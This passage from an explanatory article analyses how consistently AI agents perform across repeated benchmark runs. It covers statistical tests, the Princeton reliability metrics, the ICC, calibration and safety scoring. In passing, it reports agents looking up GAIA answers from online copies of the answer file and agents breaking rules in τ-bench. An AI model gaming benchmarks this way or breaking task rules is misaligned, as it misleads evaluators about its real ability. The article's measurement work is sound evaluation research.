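Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of repeats needed. Each repeat covers 500 tasks, so comparing two agents takes 9,000 runs if they differ by 2 points and 36,000 if they differ by 1 point. Even with that many runs, the comparison would miss a real difference of that size one time in five.

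The formula assumes that scores over repeats follow a normal distribution. Eleven of the 12 combinations passed a test for this, but with ten repeats the test would detect only large departures. The formula also assumes that the tester already knows σ, which is a more serious problem at the low end of the table. One repeat gives no information about σ, and two give very little. If a tester has to estimate σ from two repeats per agent, a t-test detects a 5-point gain only about 45% of the time when σ is 1.5. For the 2-point gain, having to estimate σ only raises the number of repeats needed from nine to ten.

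The figures also apply only to benchmarks of about this size. With a tenth as many similar tasks, σ would be √10 times as large, and detecting a 2-point gain would take almost 90 repeats, though the total number of runs would stay about the same.

A result from any number of repeats still concerns these 500 tasks. To estimate how an agent would do on similar tasks in general, Milletarì and Kundu add the variation between tasks:

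variance of the average = (B + W/n) / M

B is the variance of the agent's true success rate from task to task, W is the average variance between runs of the same task, n is the number of runs per task and M is the number of tasks. As with rankings, more runs reduce only the W term. DeepSWE-preview's mean and standard deviation give values of about 0.11 for both B and W. The standard error is 2.1 points with one run per task and 1.6 with ten, and would still be 1.5 with unlimited runs. When two agents attempt the same tasks, some of this uncertainty cancels in the difference between their scores, because a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

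Treating repeated runs as new tasks is a mistake. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, it gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs per pairing on a single coding task with a graded score. These runs describe the variation on that task far better than ten could, but they can't show whether other tasks behave the same way.

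### What makes computer-use agents unreliable

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested several on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. GPT-5, running in a harness called Agent S3, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). On roughly two tasks in five, it therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

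To look for causes, they changed one condition at a time, ran each task three times and compared it with itself under the old condition. *McNemar's test* counts a task as reliable only if every run passes. If b tasks become reliable and c stop being reliable, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a change makes 30 tasks reliable and 10 unreliable. The statistic is 20²/40 = 10, which is clearly significant. If 70 tasks improve and 50 get worse, the net gain is still 20, but the statistic is only 3.3.

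McNemar's test does not count an improvement from one success in three runs to two, but the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* does. It ranks the tasks' changes in number of successes by size and adds up the ranks of the improvements. With clearer instructions, Kimi 2.5 had a net gain of nine reliable tasks, which was not significant, but its average rise of 0.14 successes per task was significant.

| pass^3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
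|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, with feedback on what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

The clarified instructions stated what the grading program would check, so the benchmark had probably counted some reasonable readings of vague requests as errors in the original runs. The rows with retries allow up to five further attempts, so they show how much a user who notices mistakes can help more than how reliably an agent works alone.

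Removing randomness from the model had mixed effects. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined temperature zero with software that avoids the rounding differences caused by batching. This raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. All three models still had a lower pass^3 than pass^1, so some tasks still succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

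### GPT-6 Astra: progress or easy tasks?

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did far better. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it at low reasoning effort five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. That gives a pass@1 of 87.2%, a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 84%. The partial-credit scores imply that both isolated failures came in the first run, so Astra repeated every success from that run in the other four.

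Astra's pass^3 was 85.6%, compared with 45.4% for GPT-5 on the original instructions. The harnesses and task sets differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the 50 tasks to match the pattern of scores on a set of 295. When they tested the method on models left out of the selection, the estimated scores were off by 2.2 points on average, so the 50 tasks are probably not much easier than the rest.

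Part of the rise in pass^5 follows from the higher average. An agent with an 87.2% chance of passing each task would have a pass^5 of about 50%. Astra's is much higher, at 84%, because its outcome on each task hardly varied between runs, including on the six tasks it always failed.

This is progress on OSWorld, but weak evidence of consistency on harder work. A model's results are likely to vary less on tasks well within its ability than on tasks near its limit, where a small difference between runs can decide the outcome. Fable 5.1, also a 2026 frontier model, failed to repeat almost half its recorded passes on Terminal-Bench. Astra's best score on the harder OSWorld2 was 76.9%, at a higher effort setting, and Aggarwal and colleagues did not repeat that test. Repeated runs on OSWorld2 would be more informative than another five on the original tasks.

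An agent can also pass a task five times without doing the same thing each time. On a spreadsheet task to clean up film titles, Astra took between two and seven batches of actions and passed every time. Its faster method took 40 seconds, and its slower one, which entered formulas row by row, took 97. That variation is harmless, but *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) found a more worrying kind in clinical agents, which order tests, request medications and refer patients. An agent can get the same verdict on every run of a benchmark while filing a materially different order each time. In some runs, the record server rejected the order even though the agent had received a success message.

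## The Princeton reliability study: consistency as one part of dependability

An agent that passes the same task ten times in a row may still fail when a customer rewords the request or a web service returns an error. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore treat consistency as one of four parts of reliability. The other three are how well a system handles disturbances, whether its failures are predictable and how much harm they do. They took all four from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

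| Group | Measure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does the agent get the same result on a task every time? |
| | Action mix | Does it take the same kinds of action in the same proportions? |
| | Action order | Does it take them in the same order? |
| | Resources | Do its runs cost about the same? |
| Robustness | Faults | Does accuracy hold up when tools fail? |
| | Environment | Does it hold up when data formats and tool interfaces change? |
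| | Prompt | Does it hold up when the instructions are reworded? |
| Predictability | Calibration | Does the agent's stated confidence match its success rate? |
| | Discrimination | Is it more confident on tasks it passes than on tasks it fails? |
| | Brier score | How far is its confidence from the actual results? |
| Safety | Compliance | On what share of tasks does it keep to the rules? |
| | Harm severity | How serious are the violations? |

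Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so it does not include the newest ones. One of its two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the other, τ-bench, the agent handles airline customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Each model attempted each task five times.

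### Outcome consistency

If an agent passes a task with probability p and we score each run as 1 or 0, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is 0.5, where it reaches 0.25. Outcome consistency divides the variance by that maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

In practice p is the share of runs that passed, and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

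| Passes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 |

One failure in five runs lowers a task's score by almost two thirds. GPT-6 Astra had five identical results on 48 of 50 OSWorld tasks and passed four of five runs on each of the other two, so it would score 0.97 overall.

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. This is because the metric is meant to separate consistency from ability, but it makes the score uninformative without the success rate. Faults in the harness can also raise the score. In an earlier version of the Princeton harness, a missing software component made agents fail every GAIA task that involved an Excel file, and each of those tasks would have counted as perfectly consistent.

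Few runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with an even chance of passing has a true outcome consistency of 0, but in five runs it can't pass exactly half. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of five results, two are unanimous, ten split four to one and 20 split three to two. The average score is therefore

(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2

For n runs and a true consistency of C, the average score is C + (1 − C)/n, which is too high unless C is 1. We can correct a benchmark's average score S for this bias by computing (nS − 1)/(n − 1). For example, a score of 0.60 over five runs becomes 0.50.

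Rabanser and colleagues corrected the preprint's formula for outcome consistency after four readers pointed out a mistake. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the live results page, the preprint divided the sample variance, which has n − 1 in its denominator, by p(1 − p). With five runs this ratio is always 5/4 unless all the results agree, so the score came out at −0.25 and the software replaced it with 0. A task with four passes therefore scored the same as one with three. In effect, the old figure was the share of tasks with five identical results, which drops as runs are added. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each task would average 0.59 with five runs and 0.35 with ten. Outcome-consistency figures from the preprint and the final version are not comparable.

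The final version also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the answer file. An agent that looks up the answer each time would appear both accurate and consistent.

### Consistency of method and cost

Two successful runs can take different routes. Suppose an agent fixes a program twice. In one run it searches, opens a file, edits it and tests it. In the other it searches, edits, opens and tests. The runs have the same mix of actions, so they score 1 on that measure. To compare the order, Rabanser and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one. Here that is 2/4, which gives a score of 0.5.

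The 15 agents' average scores across the two benchmarks ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for action mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for action order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a sign of unstable planning. Part of the difference comes from how the measures are defined, because two runs with the same order must have the same mix, but runs with the same mix can differ in order.

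The mix scores also depend on which formula is used. The paper uses 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two runs have the same proportions of each action. Princeton's *Methodology* web page uses 1 minus the square root of that divergence. For a divergence of 0.04, the paper's formula gives 0.96 and the web page's gives 0.80.

Resource consistency uses the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean:

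resource consistency = e^(−average CV)

The average covers several resources, such as money, time and model calls. Rabanser and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls in one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. The CVs are 1.36 for tokens and 1.24 for tool calls, so the score would be 0.27. The paper's appendix includes only successful runs in this measure, while the methodology page includes all runs. This choice can change the score considerably if failed runs end early or repeat the same steps.

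Unpredictable costs make budgeting hard, but an agent can vary its methods without causing a problem. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that always follows the same steps is easier to audit, while one that tries different routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Identical output every time would be a defect in a brainstorming tool. The researchers suggest leaving action consistency out of the score where variety is useful.

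### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, is an older measure of consistency from psychology and medicine. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose it for agents. It divides the variation in results into two parts:

ICC = B / (B + W)

As before, B is the variance of the agent's success rate across tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. The ICC is 1 if repeated runs always agree and 0 if every task has the same success rate. DeepSWE-preview has an ICC of about 0.5, since its B and W are both about 0.11. Mustahsan and colleagues call values of 0.75 or more good, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, and anything lower poor.

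They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each GAIA question and on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. Outcome consistency equals 1 − 4W, so we can calculate it from their figures.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
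| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.64 |

On the hardest GAIA questions, the two measures rank GPT-5 and GPT-4o in opposite order for consistency. Two runs of GPT-5 on the same question gave different results about 19% of the time (2W), compared with 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 still had the higher ICC because GPT-4o failed almost everything, so its success rate hardly varied between questions and its B was tiny. GPT-5's higher ICC is better described as a gain in how well one run separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Mustahsan and colleagues take it as a dramatic gain in consistency, but results on a given question became less repeatable.

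The ICC therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance on every task. Its ICC is 0. If we replace half the tasks with ones it solves 10% of the time, each result is as variable as before and outcome consistency stays at 0.64, but the ICC rises to 0.64. ICCs from different benchmarks can't be compared unless their tasks are similarly varied in difficulty.

The ICC also has the advantage of giving an agent no credit for consistency merely because it usually fails. With pass-or-fail scores, B + W is close to m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate, so the ICC compares W with the variation possible at that success rate.

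Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier GAIA levels and about 32 on the hardest. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the ICC fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Much of this drop comes from their formula for B, which counts some run-to-run noise as differences between questions. Subtracting this excess, which is about W divided by the number of runs, would make smaller samples more usable.

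The advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC also rises is too strict. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was about 14 points more accurate than GPT-4o but had a lower ICC. A user might reasonably accept less repeatable results in return for more correct ones.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Consistency is the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, so outcome consistency counts for a ninth of overall reliability.

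Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought small improvements in reliability. The direction of this finding is convincing, but the two scales are not equivalent because reliability had much less room to rise. Even the weakest agent scored 0.92 on robustness, and an agent that fails every task can still have perfect outcome consistency.

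Results for individual models show where the gains came from. The airline scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the others come from its *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The baseline column gives the outcome consistency we would expect from five runs if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

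| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Baseline | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

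From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA almost doubled but outcome consistency barely changed. Overall reliability rose by 0.07, mostly because GPT-5.5 handled tool faults and rewording far better. The rise in outcome consistency on τ-bench is too small to be good evidence of improvement. With 26 tasks, one extra failure on a task that the agent otherwise always passes lowers the average by 0.64/26, or about 0.025.

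Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the table suggests that much of this comes from frequent failure. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scores 0.84 for consistency on GAIA against 0.60 for GPT-5.5, largely because it nearly always fails. Its lead is much narrower when measured as the share of the distance from each model's baseline to a perfect score, at 56% to 47%. Rabanser and colleagues note that some models became more consistent on harder GAIA questions, probably because they failed every time. They also suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which may also make their runs vary more.

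The action consistency measures compare only successful runs, according to the methodology page. A weak model's score therefore comes from the few tasks it can solve, which are probably easier and need fewer steps. This selection also favours small models.

### What identical runs leave out

Repeating a task under the same conditions doesn't test how an agent responds to different wording. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an AI travel agent handles "departing Friday morning" correctly but searches for the wrong date when another customer writes "Friday AM". To test for this, the researchers had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on these versions divided by the accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1.

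On GAIA the scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73, so rewording cut its accuracy from 33% to about 24%. Newer models generally did somewhat better. Because scores are capped at 1, chance alone can lower a score below 1 but can't raise it above, so a shortfall of a few hundredths is not evidence of a weakness. A rewording that accidentally changed the request would also lower the score.

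A test in which every tool works also can't show how an agent handles tool faults. A research agent might pass all five runs, then report that no results exist when the search service is overloaded. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls, and most models kept nearly all their accuracy. The test may have been mild, because in the published pseudocode the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. Only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls would then return an error to the agent. Even so, GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its accuracy on GAIA.

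A record of passes and failures also doesn't show whether the agent's confidence matched its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe a team that blocks software changes whenever a code-review agent is more than 85% confident of a bug. If the agent's 90%-confident warnings are right only 55% of the time, the team will block many good changes, even if the warnings are repeatable.

In the study, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. On τ-bench, the gap between Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence and its success rate averaged 67 percentage points. Calibration has improved since then, but even a well-calibrated agent's ratings may not show a user which results to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its failures the same rating as its successes.

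The predictability score doesn't fully expose this. It is

1 − average of (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An agent that always states its own average success rate, m, scores 1 − m(1 − m). For GPT-5.2 on τ-bench that would be 0.76, which is better than its actual 0.70. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84, almost exactly what it would have got by stating 80% every time. Much of the apparent gain in predictability therefore required no new ability to recognise individual failures.

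Finally, outcome consistency doesn't reflect how much harm a failure does. If one of the file-management agents described earlier misnamed a folder in all five runs and the other deleted shared documents in all five, both would score 1. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for broken rules in the full record of each run, and weighted each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of τ-bench tasks, even though its outcomes on those tasks were more consistent than GPT-5.5's on GAIA.

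### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still have a high average score. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which better consistency can't offset.

Their safety score is still an average, however:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

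The agent in their example would score 0.99. Either CVaR over the worst 1% of runs or a pass-or-fail requirement would reflect the harm. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose such requirements for banks in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Under their draft scheme, an agent that fails a safety requirement gets no reliability profile, even if its average performance is high.

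### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that a model that never fails must be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But they argue that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models stop failing, agents with equal accuracy can differ in consistency, like the two described earlier that both succeed 60% of the time.

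The study's results partly support the objection. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest overall reliability scores, and the rank correlation between accuracy and reliability across all 15 agents is 0.88. The correlation between accuracy and outcome consistency alone is only about 0.57. On GAIA, two agents with similar accuracies (30.8% and 33.2%) had different outcome consistencies (0.73 and 0.58). The less consistent agent had the better predictability score, 0.78 against 0.64, so neither was more reliable on both measures.

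A model with an average success rate of m has a true outcome consistency of at least (2m − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. A model that solves 99% of a benchmark therefore needs little further testing for consistency on those tasks, while one that solves 80% could be quite erratic, perfectly repeatable or somewhere in between.
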